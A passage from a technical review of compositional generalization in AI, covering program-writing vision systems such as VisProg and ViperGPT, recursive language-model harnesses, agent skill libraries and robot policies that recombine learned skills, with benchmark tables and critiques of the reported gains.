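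- **Missing skills.** They removed 8 functions from the reinforcement-learning data, which lowered accuracy on chains that used them. Putting the functions back on their own did not help much with longer chains, but putting back chains that contained them did. Routing rules behaved the same way.
- **Pairing the two stages.** Reinforcement learning generalized best when its chains did not overlap with those in the supervised data, and worst when the supervised data already included all of them. Supervised training also had to cover every function. Leaving out four lowered the final accuracy on unseen chains of three from 55% to 36%.

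The second and third results agree with *Compositional-ARC*, where examples of two changes together mattered far more than examples of single changes. In both cases, models learned to combine parts mainly by practising combinations. The fourth result may explain why Fu and Liu saw smaller gains. They seem to have used the same training set for reinforcement learning as for the supervised stage, which was the weakest pairing in Kong and colleagues' experiments. This is only a guess, because the tasks and the form of the answers also differ.

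The experiments show fairly convincingly that reinforcement learning on combinations improves recombination in this setting. They are weaker evidence that the model contains separate modules, because accuracy on new chains measures only behaviour. Kong and colleagues looked for the same effect in real models by labelling the steps in solutions to 643 mathematics problems from Qwen3-4B and its "thinking" version, which had more reinforcement learning. The thinking version used a greater variety of short sequences of steps, which is consistent with freer recombination but could have other causes. They leave extending their controlled method to mathematics, code and tool use for future work.

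### No frontier scores on the old tests

Nobody appears to have published scores for the strongest language models of 2026 on SCAN, COGS or CFQ. Fu and Liu's results are the newest on these tests, and they come from small models that were already two years old. Researchers now tend to cite these benchmarks as background. For example, *Reflective Compositional Grounding for Natural-Language-to-SPARQL* (October 2026), a paper on turning questions into database queries, cites CFQ and COGS this way and notes that its own tests are not a CFQ-style split.

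One likely reason is that the scores of 2022 left little room for improvement. Another is that pretrained models may already have seen the held-out combinations in training, which *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026) calls combination leakage. *COGITAO* (2025), a benchmark of visual grid puzzles, includes an experiment with frontier models on unseen combinations of transformations, but cautions that the intended test cannot be done on such models because their training data are not public. Today's best models can probably solve SCAN with a few examples, but a high score would not tell us much about whether they had recombined anything.

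Some newer tests resemble the old ones but are harder. *CompoST* (Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano, 2025) uses questions over DBpedia, a database of facts from Wikipedia, built so that the smaller questions together contain all the pieces of the larger ones. For example, a model that can answer "Who is the spouse of the child of Marian Shields Robinson?" and "Who is the spouse of Michelle Obama and parent of Malia Obama?" has everything it needs to work out who is both married to Marian Shields Robinson's child and a parent of Malia Obama. The paper measures F1, which compares the answers the model's query returns with the correct answers and is 1 when they match exactly.

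A fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored 0.45 when training included questions with up to three quarters of the full question's links, 0.26 when training stopped at half, and 0.09 when it stopped at a quarter. Some of the difficulty is knowing DBpedia's names for things, so Schmidt and colleagues also put solved smaller questions in the prompt that together contained every piece required. Even then, no model scored above 0.57. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and smaller ones, all from 2024 or early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

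ROBOGRID, from *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs* (2026), is more similar to SCAN. The model has to follow a new grammar for robot instructions, given in its prompt, with instructions nested ten levels deep. Larger models were not consistently better at matching the required structure. All the models did much worse when invented words replaced meaningful ones, and T5 had a similar drop on COGS.

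Xu, Wang and Wang avoid splits by asking the model for the rules themselves. Their task turns a string of four letters into a 4 × 4 grid of dots and stars. Each letter has two possible values and controls four cells. The model sees all 16 strings with their grids and has to write a Python program that reproduces them. A program that captures the structure needs only eight rules, one for each value of each letter. Each rule links one letter to four cells, so the rules contain 8 × 5 = 40 items. A program that lists all 16 cases, each with four letters and 16 cells, contains 16 × 20 = 320.

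When each letter controlled one row of the grid, o3-mini's programs averaged 47 items and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 46, close to the ideal. When each letter controlled four cells scattered at random, the averages rose to 318 and 292, though both models still made only about 0.1 errors in 16 cases. o3-mini's programs gave the right answers but captured almost none of the rules, like the network Goodale and Mascarenhas described that stores four sentences as a list. These are reasoning models from early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

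## Language models that call modules, programs and stored skills

In least-to-most prompting, one language model both splits a problem into pieces and solves them. From 2022, researchers also let the model pass pieces to something else, such as an object detector, a few lines of Python, a fresh copy of itself or a stored set of instructions. Like neural module networks, these systems combine modules according to a layout, but a pretrained language model writes the layout instead of a grammar parser or a small trained predictor. Most of the modules are also pretrained.

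These systems contain pretrained models, whereas CGPS and LeAR competed with them. Researchers therefore usually compare a pretrained model with modules added to the same or a similar model alone. A gain means that the modules supplied something the model lacked, but it is not evidence that a network built from modules would beat a pretrained one.

### Programs that call vision models

*Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) presents VisProg, a system in which GPT-3 writes a program for each new instruction. The prompt contains example instructions with hand-written programs, followed by the new instruction. Each line of the program calls one of 20 modules on specified inputs and stores the output under a name that later lines can use. Some modules are trained networks, such as a face detector, and others are ordinary functions, such as cropping or counting. VisProg uses all of them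 without further training.

To answer a question about whether a small truck is to the left or right of some people in helmets, VisProg runs a program that locates the people, crops the part of the image to their left and checks it for a small truck. The program returns "left" if it finds one and "right" if not.

The example comes from GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs, many of which take several steps to answer. VisProg scored 50.5% on a sample of GQA, compared with 47.8% for ViLT, the model it uses to answer simple questions about images. VisProg's score came from a majority vote over five runs with different examples in the prompt; a single run with random examples gained only 0.4 points over ViLT. VisProg can also judge whether statements about pairs of images are true by running ViLT on each image separately. It scored 62.4% on that task, compared with 76.3% for a version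 of ViLT fine-tuned for it.

Gupta and Kembhavi inspected about 100 GQA answers and found that the leading cause of error was a wrong program, which affected 16% of the answers. Layout prediction was also a weak point of module networks.

Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023), in *ViperGPT*, had a language model write ordinary Python instead. The model was OpenAI's Codex, in the code-davinci-002 version that least-to-most prompting also used. Its prompt describes the available functions, with their inputs, outputs and some examples, but leaves out the code that implements them. Take the question "How many muffins can each kid have for it to be fair?", asked about a photograph of two children and eight muffins:

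1. Codex receives the function descriptions and the question, but not the photograph, and writes a short Python function.
2. The Python interpreter runs `image_patch.find("muffin")`. This calls GLIP, a pretrained object detector, which returns eight regions of the image.
3. The same function with "kid" returns two regions.
4. The last line divides one count by the other, 8 // 2, and the answer is 4.

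Codex supplies the knowledge that "fair" means an equal split, and Python does the division exactly. Surís and colleagues argue that a single network trained end to end cannot be trusted to get this right for other numbers of muffins. But the program's answer depends on the detector's accuracy. If GLIP missed one muffin, the program would compute 7 // 2 and return 3.

ViperGPT's other modules estimate depth, compare images with text, look up facts with GPT-3 and answer simple questions about an image with BLIP-2, a pretrained model that takes an image and text. BLIP-2 can also answer the full questions on its own, so it was the main baseline. On GQA, ViperGPT scored 48.1% and BLIP-2 scored 44.7%. On OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge, ViperGPT scored 51.9% and BLIP-2 scored 45.9%. Models trained on these datasets did better, reaching 72.1% on GQA and 58.8% on OK-VQA.

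### Where ViperGPT's gain came from

Surís and colleagues chose a different set of ViperGPT modules for each task, while BLIP-2 runs the same way on all of them. Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun (2023), in *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition*, tested how much this choice mattered by giving ViperGPT the full set of modules every time. Its lead over BLIP-2 shrank from 6.2 points to 2.1 on GQA, and on OK-VQA it went from 11.1 points ahead to 3.6 behind.

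Part of the drop comes from the choice of baseline. When Khandelwal and colleagues ran BLIP-2 themselves, it scored a few points below its published results, and against those published results the original gain averages only 4.7 points. They also lacked the original task-specific prompts, which Surís and colleagues had not released, so some of the loss may come from the prompts rather than the modules. But their version of ViperGPT scores below the published BLIP-2 results on both datasets, so the main conclusion holds with either baseline.

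They also ran ViperGPT without BLIP-2, and with BLIP-2 as its only module. Another method, successive prompting, uses no code. A language model generates one follow-up question at a time in plain English and BLIP-2 answers it, until the language model has enough information to answer the original question. A language model judged the free-text answers in the table, because exact matching would mark "riding a horse" wrong when the expected answer is "horseback riding". The last two columns show ordinary multiple-choice accuracy.

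| System | VQAv2 | GQA | OK-VQA | A-OKVQA | A-OKVQA, choices | ScienceQA, choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 alone | 64.8 | 51.1 | 59.5 | 63.5 | 26.2 | 37.0 |
| ViperGPT, all modules | 63.9 | 52.6 | 57.1 | 61.7 | 52.9 | 36.0 |
| ViperGPT without BLIP-2 | 55.0 | 46.9 | 49.6 | 44.9 | 43.1 | 33.2 |
| ViperGPT, only BLIP-2 (better of two prompts) | 64.4 | 47.8 | 53.8 | 57.8 | 58.9 | 47.7 |
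| Successive prompting | 57.8 | 47.7 | 45.1 | 55.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 |

ViperGPT's performance seems to come mostly from BLIP-2, one of the modules its programs call. With BLIP-2 as the only module, ViperGPT kept about 95% of its score on free-text questions and improved on multiple choice. Its programs often just passed the whole question to BLIP-2.

ViperGPT's large lead over BLIP-2 on A-OKVQA's multiple-choice questions probably comes from how the options are chosen, not from its modules. BLIP-2 alone picks the option it rates most probable, while ViperGPT gives a free-text answer that a separate language model matches to the nearest option. The same matching step would also help BLIP-2.

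Khandelwal and colleagues credit modularity with making ViperGPT robust, because it kept 84% of its free-text score without BLIP-2. That figure depends heavily on the judge used to score the answers. By the datasets' usual metrics, ViperGPT without BLIP-2 kept less than half of its score, and on OK-VQA it fell from 37.2% to 7.7%. In a sample of cases where the judge and the usual metrics disagreed, the judge was right 93% of the time, but the sample did not include answers from ViperGPT without BLIP-2.

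Successive prompting did nearly as well as the comparable version of ViperGPT on most free-text questions and better on multiple choice. This suggests that splitting a question into parts can help even without code. Code also adds a source of failure, since only 79% of ViperGPT's programs ran without an error on ScienceQA.

### Newer tests on images

The models on both sides of this comparison have improved since 2023. In *No Labels, No Problem*, Marsili and Gkioxari (2025) had several language models write programs that call an object detector, a depth estimator and a model that answers questions about a cropped region. They also report how well models with the same names answered directly from the image. Their benchmarks include Omni3D-Bench for sizes and distances in three dimensions, RoboSpatial for the positions of objects, and CountBenchQA for counting.

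| Model | Omni3D-Bench, program | Omni3D-Bench, direct | RoboSpatial, program | RoboSpatial, direct | CountBenchQA, program | CountBenchQA, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.0 | 35.0 | 56.6 | 57.9 | 67.6 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37.0 | 34.6 | 57.0 | 60.9 | 62.1 | 88.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.6 | 32.5 | 55.7 | 59.6 | 65.2 | 77.6 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 32.0 | 22.7 | 58.3 | 39.9 | 66.2 | 71.5 |

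Programs helped when the answer depended on arithmetic with measured distances, but scored 5 to 27 points lower on counting. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of modules, because the question-answering module was GPT-5-mini, which is newer than the models in the table. The Omni3D-Bench test had only 100 questions, so the leads of GPT-4o and Gemini could be due to chance.

The counting losses come largely from the detector. Marsili and Gkixoari used other models to check the detector's output and retrained it on the detections that passed. Their system, which writes programs with an eight-billion-parameter model, then scored 75.9% on CountBenchQA, up from 67.6% but still well below Gemini's 88.6%.

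Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026) tested generalization more directly in *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* by keeping the rule fixed and increasing the number of objects in the image. One task was to decide whether all objects of the same shape have the same colour, and another was to add two handwritten numbers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with seven billion weights, only on the images with the fewest objects. ViperGPT used the same model as a module, with GPT-4o writing the programs.

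| System | Shapes, 3 objects | Shapes, 5 | Shapes, 7 | Addition, 3 digits | Addition, 5 | Addition, 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, direct | 65.1% | 62.1% | 66.6% | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, fine-tuned on 3 | 100.0% | 64.3% | 57.8% | 79.7% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| ViperGPT | 96.6% | 91.2% | 84.7% | 19.7% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| VLC | 96.0% | 90.0% | 92.2% | 54.6% | 57.8% | 52.1% |

On the smallest images, fine-tuning raised accuracy to almost 100% on shapes and about 80% on addition. With more objects, the fine-tuned model did only slightly better than the original, or worse, a pattern familiar from SCAN. ViperGPT did much better on shapes because its program applies to any number of objects. It failed at addition, even though its programs were correct, because the detector could not find the digits. Chen and colleagues' own system, VLC, has the vision-language model transcribe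 the objects and then applies the rule with a logic circuit. Its accuracy tracked how well the model recognised the objects. But someone had to supply the exact rule, much as someone had to supply the layouts for module networks.

The model that assembles the modules can also be trained. *Visual Set Program Synthesizer* (2026) trains a seven-billion-parameter model to write programs that answer questions about sets of objects. It scored 93.8%, while the best model that answered directly, which was ten times larger, scored 38.6%. VisProg and ViperGPT, which learn to write programs from a few examples in the prompt, also scored far lower. This suggests that, at least on this test, the quality of the programs was a bigger obstacle than the modules.

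Another response is to drop the fixed list of modules. *PyVision* (2025) argues that such a list limits a system to certain tasks and makes the external vision models a bottleneck. It gives the language model only Python, and the model writes the tools each image requires.

### Keeping a long input outside the model

Vision programs split a question into steps. A similar approach can split a very long input, with the language model itself as the main module.

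A harness is the program around a language model that decides what each call to the model receives and what happens to its output. In a common design, the harness adds every action and result to one growing text and sends all of it to the model at each step. On a long job, that text can become unlike anything in the model's training. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, study an alternative called a recursive language model, which keeps the input outside the model. Suppose a file holds 8,000 short questions and the task is to count those that ask about a place:

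1. The harness stores the file as a variable in a running Python session. The main call to the model, called the root, receives the task and the length of the file, but not its text.
2. The root writes code that prints a few lines, which shows how the file is laid out. The harness cuts off any printout longer than about 20,000 characters.
3. The root writes code that divides the file into batches of 100 questions and sends each batch to a separate call, with instructions to label every question. These sub-calls run in parallel, and each starts with an empty history.
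4. Python counts the labels, and the root checks the total and submits it.

With 64,000 questions, there would be eight times as many sub-calls, but each would still receive 100 short questions, and the root could write almost the same program. Zhang and colleagues call such a task locally in-distribution, meaning that each call gets an input the model can handle reliably, whether or not that input occurred in training, even if the task as a whole is new. Vector-NMN's narrow connections between modules had a similar purpose, since they kept each module's input simple when the layout was new.

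### Training on short tasks, testing on long ones

Zhang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model with GRPO on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. They compared four set-ups:

- The plain model receives the whole input in its prompt.
- Pi is a coding agent that reads the input from a file with terminal commands and can hand work to helper agents.
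- The Python session stores the input as a variable, as in the recursive harness, but cannot make sub-calls.
- The recursive harness has both the Python session and the sub-calls.

The main experiment used a separately trained model for each task. The recursive harness's score on the long versions rose along with its score on the short ones. The plain model often learned the short tasks faster but improved much less on the long ones. The table shows scores on the long versions, from 0 to 1, from a follow-up in which one training run mixed all six short tasks.

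| Task | Times longer | Plain | Pi | Python session | Recursive, untrained | Recursive, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCRv2 (find messages in a long conversation) | 64 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| GraphWalks (follow links in a graph) | 2–8 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| LongBench-Pro (mixed long documents) | 8 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| OOLONG (label many items and add up) | 8 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
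| OOLONG-Pairs (find matching pairs of items) | 4 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Ada-LEval (pick the best answer from many) | 16 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

The trained recursive harness scored highest on every task, but by very different margins. On LongBench-Pro, its 0.40 and the plain model's 0.37 are too close to separate on a test of 115 questions. On GraphWalks, the Python session without sub-calls came fairly close to the harness, because one short program can follow links in a graph of any size. No such program works for OOLONG, where a model has to read every item, and the harness's lead there came from its sub-calls. The MRCRv2 row is less informative about the plain model, because inputs of two to four million tokens far exceed what it can take in.

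These results depended on training the model to write programs that use the recursive harness well. Before training, the model with the harness clearly outperformed the plain model only on GraphWalks.

Zhang and colleagues also changed the subject matter between training and test, using three pairs of tasks. In one pair, the model trained on classifying questions by type and was tested on spam messages in an input four times longer. In another, it trained on finding texts with a similar writing style and was tested on finding related mathematics problems. The recursive harness transferred best in all three pairs, while the plain model's gains in training hardly carried over.

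To check their explanation, they compared the root's programs on long tasks with those from training and found them very similar. Sub-calls on OOLONG were also about as accurate in the long tasks as in the short ones. Reusing learned procedures does not always help, however. Pi also reused what it had learned, but that included habits such as reading a fixed portion of the data, which fail when the input grows.

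### RLM-27B

Practice on the six short tasks transferred poorly to harder benchmarks with other structures. It raised the average score of a stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, from 46.1 to only 48.5 in the recursive harness. Zhang and colleagues therefore built practice tasks for each of eight benchmarks. Claude Opus 5.5 received separate examples from the benchmark and some of the model's attempts, worked out a program that could solve such tasks, and wrote new tasks with different content that the same program would solve. For three benchmarks, prepared answers replaced the sub-calls so that the root could practise with less computation. Fine-tuning on about 8,000 root-level solutions, plus some examples for sub-calls, produced RLM-27B.

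All the columns except the last use Qwen3.8-27B without this extra training.

| Benchmark | Plain | Pi | Python session | Recursive | RLM-27B, recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongReason | 69.1 | 80.7 | 79.6 | 85.3 | 90.1 |
| LooGLE-v2 | 44.1 | 61.6 | 51.0 | 51.4 | 82.0 |
| CTC-Bench | 7.9 | 1.0 | 12.4 | 19.1 | 39.8 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 54.0 | 34.7 | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| OOLONG-Real | 20.7 | 16.8 | 20.6 | 33.3 | 43.2 |
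| CorpusQA | 28.2 | 26.2 | 49.6 | 48.4 | 61.6 |
| OBLIQ-Bench | 15.6 | 0.7 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 15.2 |
| ExpertLongBench | 58.2 | 38.2 | 29.8 | 53.1 | 71.2 |
| Average | 30.5 | 34.9 | 36.5 | 46.1 | 58.5 |

Zhang and colleagues report a 26.9% improvement for RLM-27B, whose average is 12.4 points above that of the untrained model. This gain comes from training, since both models used the recursive harness. The harness itself raised the untrained model's average from 30.5 to 46.1, but part of that increase comes from BrowseComp-Plus, where the collection of 456 million tokens is too large for the plain model to take in. Without that benchmark, the harness raised the average from about 35 to 43.

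Without extra training, simpler set-ups matched or beat the recursive harness on half of the benchmarks. Pi led by ten points on LooGLE-v2, the Python session tied on CorpusQA, and the plain model was slightly ahead on OBLIQ-Bench and ExpertLongBench. Even RLM-27B, which had synthetic training, did no better than the plain model on OBLIQ-Bench. The weaker 30-billion-weight model averaged 22.6 with no harness and 15.3 with the recursive one. Zhang and colleagues did not give Pi or the Python session the synthetic training, so it is unclear how much of RLM-27B's gain depends on recursion.

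RLM-27B used about 385,000 tokens per task, compared with about 721,000 for the untrained model, because it took a third as many turns and handed work to sub-calls in 97% of tasks instead of 43%. But it wrote about 65,000 tokens per task, up from about 15,000. If written tokens cost five times as much as read ones, RLM-27B is only about a sixth cheaper per task, even though it uses about half as many tokens.

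In least-to-most prompting, people wrote out how to split a SCAN command. For RLM-27B, another language model supplied the structure by designing practice tasks with the same solution, working from examples of each benchmark. This is close to Lake's meta-training, which worked because he knew which words to shuffle. RLM-27B's scores are good evidence that a model can learn a way of splitting tasks and apply it to new content, but weaker evidence that it can find a suitable split for a kind of task it hasn't been prepared for.

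A last experiment tested whether such learned procedures combine. Each problem was a chain of four tasks, in which solving one reveals the next. Zhang and colleagues drew the tasks from a set that RLM-27B solved 97.5% of the time, so it would solve about 90% of the chains if it combined the tasks perfectly. It solved 55.2%. Training it to solve one task and pass the rest to a fresh copy of the whole harness raised the score to 77.5%, while only suggesting this in the prompt lowered it from 55.2% to 47.2%. The same training lowered the score of the original Qwen3.8-27B from 19.3% to 9.9%, so passing work on helped only the model that could already solve the individual tasks.

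### Skill libraries

In both visual programs and recursive harnesses, the model writes a new program for each problem and then discards it. A skill library saves the programs that work so that later programs can call them. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft, is the best-known early example. It used GPT-4 to write a small program for each goal and added the ones that succeeded to its library.

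By 2026, a skill usually means a folder of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads when it is relevant to a task. *SkillsBench* (2026) runs the same agent on the same tasks with and without skills that people selected and edited, and uses automatic checks to decide whether each attempt passes. These skills raised the pass rate by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points in three agent set-ups.

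The benchmark also tests whether agents can write useful skills for themselves. One session of the agent writes skills for a task, and a new session attempts the task with those skills but none of the reasoning behind them. Pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. The survey *SoK* (2026) reports smaller average effects on the same benchmark, a gain of 16.2 points from curated skills and a loss of 1.3 from self-written ones. The size of the loss is uncertain, but neither source reports a benefit from self-written skills.

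Models can produce useful skills, but apparently not in a single attempt without feedback. *Skill∞* (2026) starts with a generic skill and improves it automatically over repeated rounds. On SkillsBench, the agent passed 45.5% of tasks with no skill, 42.9% with skills it wrote itself, 56.4% with curated skills and 60.7% with the optimised ones. Another automatic method, SkillEvolver, reached 54.5%.

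These comparisons are clean because only the skills change, but they measure something narrower than reuse. A curated skill contains an expert's knowledge of how to do a job, and the agent might benefit as much from the same text in an ordinary prompt. *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that agents write their own skills for a single task they already know about, then use them immediately. Voyager's premise was that a skill from one task would help with later ones. Testing that would require agents to build a library before they know which tasks they will use it for.

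An agent with a large skill library also has to choose which skills to use. This is the layout problem again, and it gets harder as the library grows. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reran SkillsBench under increasingly realistic conditions. The agent first had to load all the curated skills, then could decide which to load, then had to pick them out from among irrelevant ones, and finally had to search for them in a collection of 34,000. The pass rate dropped substantially over these steps, even though the right skills were available throughout.

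## Combining skills in robot policies and in model weights

The skills in a library are stored outside the language model as text or code, and a program has to load them. Researchers have also tried to combine skills inside a trained network, as Devin and colleagues did in 2019 with plan vectors for small simulated agents. Newer work applies the idea to policies trained on tens of thousands of real robot demonstrations, to pretrained robot models, and directly to the weights of pretrained networks.

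### Temporal representation alignment

A plan vector represents the remaining work because the system subtracts what the agent has already done. *Temporal Representation Alignment* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) combines known steps without subtraction, a planner or a list of subtasks. It adds a loss that makes the vector for a state similar to the vectors for later states in the same demonstration.

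Suppose one demonstration starts in state s, with a drawer closed, and ends in state w, with the drawer open. Another starts in w and ends in state g, with a mushroom from the drawer on the table. An imitation policy trained on both learns to reach w from s, and g from w. If a user asks for g from s, the policy faces a combination of state and goal that never occurred in training. Asking for w first and then g would work, but the user or another system would have to choose w as the intermediate goal.

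The system has an encoder φ for the current state, an encoder ψ for goals and an encoder ξ for instructions. In training, each state sᵢ in a batch comes with a state sᵢ⁺ from a random number of steps later in the same demonstration. The temporal loss is

L = −Σᵢ log [ exp(φ(sᵢ)·ψ(sᵢ⁺)) / Σⱼ exp(φ(sᵢ)·ψ(sⱼ⁺)) ],

plus a mirror-image term that matches later states to earlier ones. The loss treats the problem as multiple choice, in which the encoders have to identify the true future of sᵢ among all the futures in the batch. With four candidates, a score of 2 for the true one and 0 for the others gives it a probability of 0.71 and a loss of 0.34. A second loss of the same form matches the final state of a demonstration to its instruction. The third part is ordinary imitation, in which the policy receives the vector of the goal or the instruction and learns to copy the demonstrator's action.

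The temporal loss pulls both ψ(w) and ψ(g) towards φ(w), because w is the end of the first demonstration and the start of the second. The two goal vectors therefore end up close together. When the drawer is closed and the user asks for the mushroom, the policy receives a vector much like the one for "drawer open", which it has been trained to act on. Once the drawer is open, the pair (w, g) is also one from training.

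Myers and colleagues also prove a bound on the error for longer tasks, assuming that the policy works through such waypoints. For tasks up to α times as long as those in training, with α no greater than 2, the extra squared error is at most (α − 1)/(2α), which is 0.25 for tasks twice as long. But actions lie between 0 and 1, so a policy that always output 0.5 would never have a larger squared error than that, and the experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof.

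They trained the policy on BridgeData V2, which has over 50,000 recorded robot trajectories, and tested it with a real arm on 13 tasks in four new scenes. Tasks in one scene had a single step. Tasks in the other three involved completing several similar steps, moving several food items, or completing steps that depend on earlier ones. The main pretrained comparison was Octo, a 2024 policy whose larger training set includes all of BridgeData. The table gives success rates for instructions in words, and its last column shows results for the same policy trained without the temporal loss.

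| Task | With temporal loss | Octo | Without temporal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the spoons on the towels | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Open the drawer | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Take the item out of the drawer | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Put corn, banana and sushi in the bowl | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Corn on the plate, then sushi in the pot | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Average of all 13 tasks | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

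Myers and colleagues report an overall improvement of more than 40% on new combinations. The test was small, with only five or ten attempts per task, judging by the success rates and their error margins. The gains on the drawer scene are not statistically significant, but the gap between 0.78 and 0.20 over 13 tasks is too large to be noise, and those two policies differ only in the temporal loss.

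The gains were smaller when the robot received a picture of the goal instead of an instruction. Given a picture, the policy succeeded 43% of the time on tasks with dependent steps, against 20% for the best alternative. In simulation, training with the loss outperformed plain imitation in four of the five environments that require joining short demonstrations. But it did not match reinforcement learning on every task. It scored 9% on a cube-moving task with noisy demonstrations, while the best reinforcement-learning method scored 99%.

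### Familiar skills in new combinations

Many robot policies now start from a vision-language model pretrained on images and text, and add a part that produces robot actions. Researchers call these vision-language-action models, such as π0.5. Users usually fine-tune such a model on demonstrations from their own robot. Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Scene, Different Task* that, even with pretraining, fine-tuned models often fail to combine two skills they can perform separately.

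Yang and colleagues tested four publicly released models, already fine-tuned on a simulated benchmark called LIBERO, without further training. Six of the demonstrated tasks involve moving an object to a place, such as "put the wine bottle on the rack" and "put the bowl on the stove". The researchers built five new tasks from the same objects and places, such as "put the wine bottle on the stove". The last two columns of the table show how often a model carried out one of the old tasks instead of the new one.

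| Model | Demonstrated tasks | New combinations | Did an old task with the same object | Did an old task with the same place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.6% | 2.9% | 9.6% | 48.8% |
| π0.5 | 97.4% | 50.9% | 38.4% | 2.8% |
| π0-FAST | 88.8% | 19.5% | 41.9% | 4.1% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 96.1% | 2.0% | 39.3% | 25.5% |

In one attempt at "put the wine bottle on the stove", π0.5 picked up the bottle but put it on the rack, as in one of the demonstrated tasks. With an empty instruction, it turned on the stove in one trial and put the bowl on the plate in another.

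Yang and colleagues attribute much of this to a visual shortcut. If every demonstration that lifts the wine bottle takes it to the cabinet or the rack, the image of a gripper holding the bottle narrows down what comes next. The policy can then copy the demonstrations well while largely ignoring that part of the instruction. The image model made a similar mistake when it learned from CLEVR that cubes are not red. The shortcut probably doesn't account for everything, because about a third of attempts by three of the models completed no task, and in some of these the gripper never grasped the object.

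Changing fewer weights in fine-tuning sometimes helped, as it had for T5. In a second benchmark with coloured cubes and plates, π0.5 succeeded on 8.4% of new combinations after full fine-tuning and on 46.3% when fine-tuning made only a restricted update to its vision-language part. π0 and GR00T N1.7 stayed below 3% with either kind of fine-tuning.

### Three repairs

#### Skill alignment

Yang and colleagues changed the fine-tuning itself. Their method, CRAFT, trains the model on instructions that no demonstration carried out, using actions from other demonstrations:

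1. It takes a frame in which the robot carries the blue cube towards the blue plate, and changes the instruction to name the green plate. No recorded action fits this pair.
2. The model computes a skill vector from the frame and the new instruction. A separate state vector depends on the image alone.
3. The training program finds a real demonstration of placing something on the green plate, and takes the state vector and the recorded action from there.
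4. The part of the model that produces actions receives the skill vector from step 2 and the state vector from step 3. Its output has to match the recorded action.

The error can fall only if the skill vector from step 2 comes to represent "place on the green plate". Like the shuffled verbs in Lake's meta-training, the changed instructions make it useless to memorise which plate goes with which cube. CRAFT also uses changes that should have no immediate effect. For example, naming a different plate while the robot is still reaching for the blue cube should not change its next movement. π0.5 succeeded on 84.2% of new combinations with both kinds of change, but on only 14.7% with the first kind alone and 0.4% with the second alone.

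The benchmark has four cubes and four plates, and the demonstrations cover only the four same-colour pairs out of 16. On the other 12, CRAFT raised the success rate from 2.8% to 64.3% for π0 and from 1.1% to 72.1% for GR00T N1.7. When the task also included pressing a button, π0.5's success rate rose from 0.7% to 62.6%. On a real robot, its successes rose from 9 to 43 out of 60 attempts.

The simulation scores are somewhat inflated because Yang and colleagues chose the best training checkpoint using the same test runs they report, though they did this for every method. CRAFT also assumes that the steps always come in the same order and that every skill appears in some demonstration.

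#### Referential guidance

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Where, Preserving How*, left the model's weights alone. They split the chance of completing a step into two factors:

P(success) = P(reaching the right object) × P(success, given that the robot reached it).

They argue that new combinations mostly damage the first factor. Their program, ReGuide, runs alongside the unchanged policy. It identifies the object named in the instruction and uses the policy's planned movements to predict where the gripper is heading. If the gripper is heading for the wrong object or stops making progress, ReGuide moves it near the right one, to a position and angle calculated from the demonstrations. The policy then takes over again, within limits on its movements that also come from the demonstrations.

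On 16 altered LIBERO tasks, ReGuide raised success from 39.0% to 94.5% for π0.5, from 14.0% to 70.8% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 13.0% to 69.1% for GR00T N1.7. These tests used exact object positions from the simulator. With positions estimated from images, π0.5 reached 87.5%. On a real robot, success on recombined tasks and unfamiliar objects rose from 15% to 90% over 100 attempts, and performance on the original tasks did not decline.

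Other experiments tested whether the policy can still handle the objects. Moving the gripper to the right starting position and then handing control to the policy raised successful grasps from 64.5% to 95.8% on eight of the altered tasks. Replacing the policy's actions after the handover with a fixed "descend and close" movement cut overall success from 94.5% to 38.1%. So the policy contributes the fine manipulation, but a separate program that someone had to design chooses the object and destination, which is close to giving a module network its layout.

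#### Training on composed actions

Peng, Lu and Peng (2026), in *Unleashing More Actions via Action Compositional Training for VLA Models*, had the model generate demonstrations of the missing combinations. They used a technique that Quanyi Li had developed for steering a model while it runs. Averaging the model's internal vectors for the instruction words over many demonstrations of a task gives a vector T for that task. To perform the first part of task 1 and then the second part of task 2, the program changes the internal vectors h at each step:

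h ← h + (1 − α)T₁ + αT₂ − [(1 − α)T₂ + αT₁],

where α rises from 0 to 1 during the episode. This simplifies to h + (1 − 2α)(T₁ − T₂). At the start, the program adds the difference between the two tasks, halfway through it adds nothing, and at the end it subtracts the difference. The sum resembles plan arithmetic, except that a fixed timetable determines when the first task gives way to the second, and the agent's actual progress plays no part.

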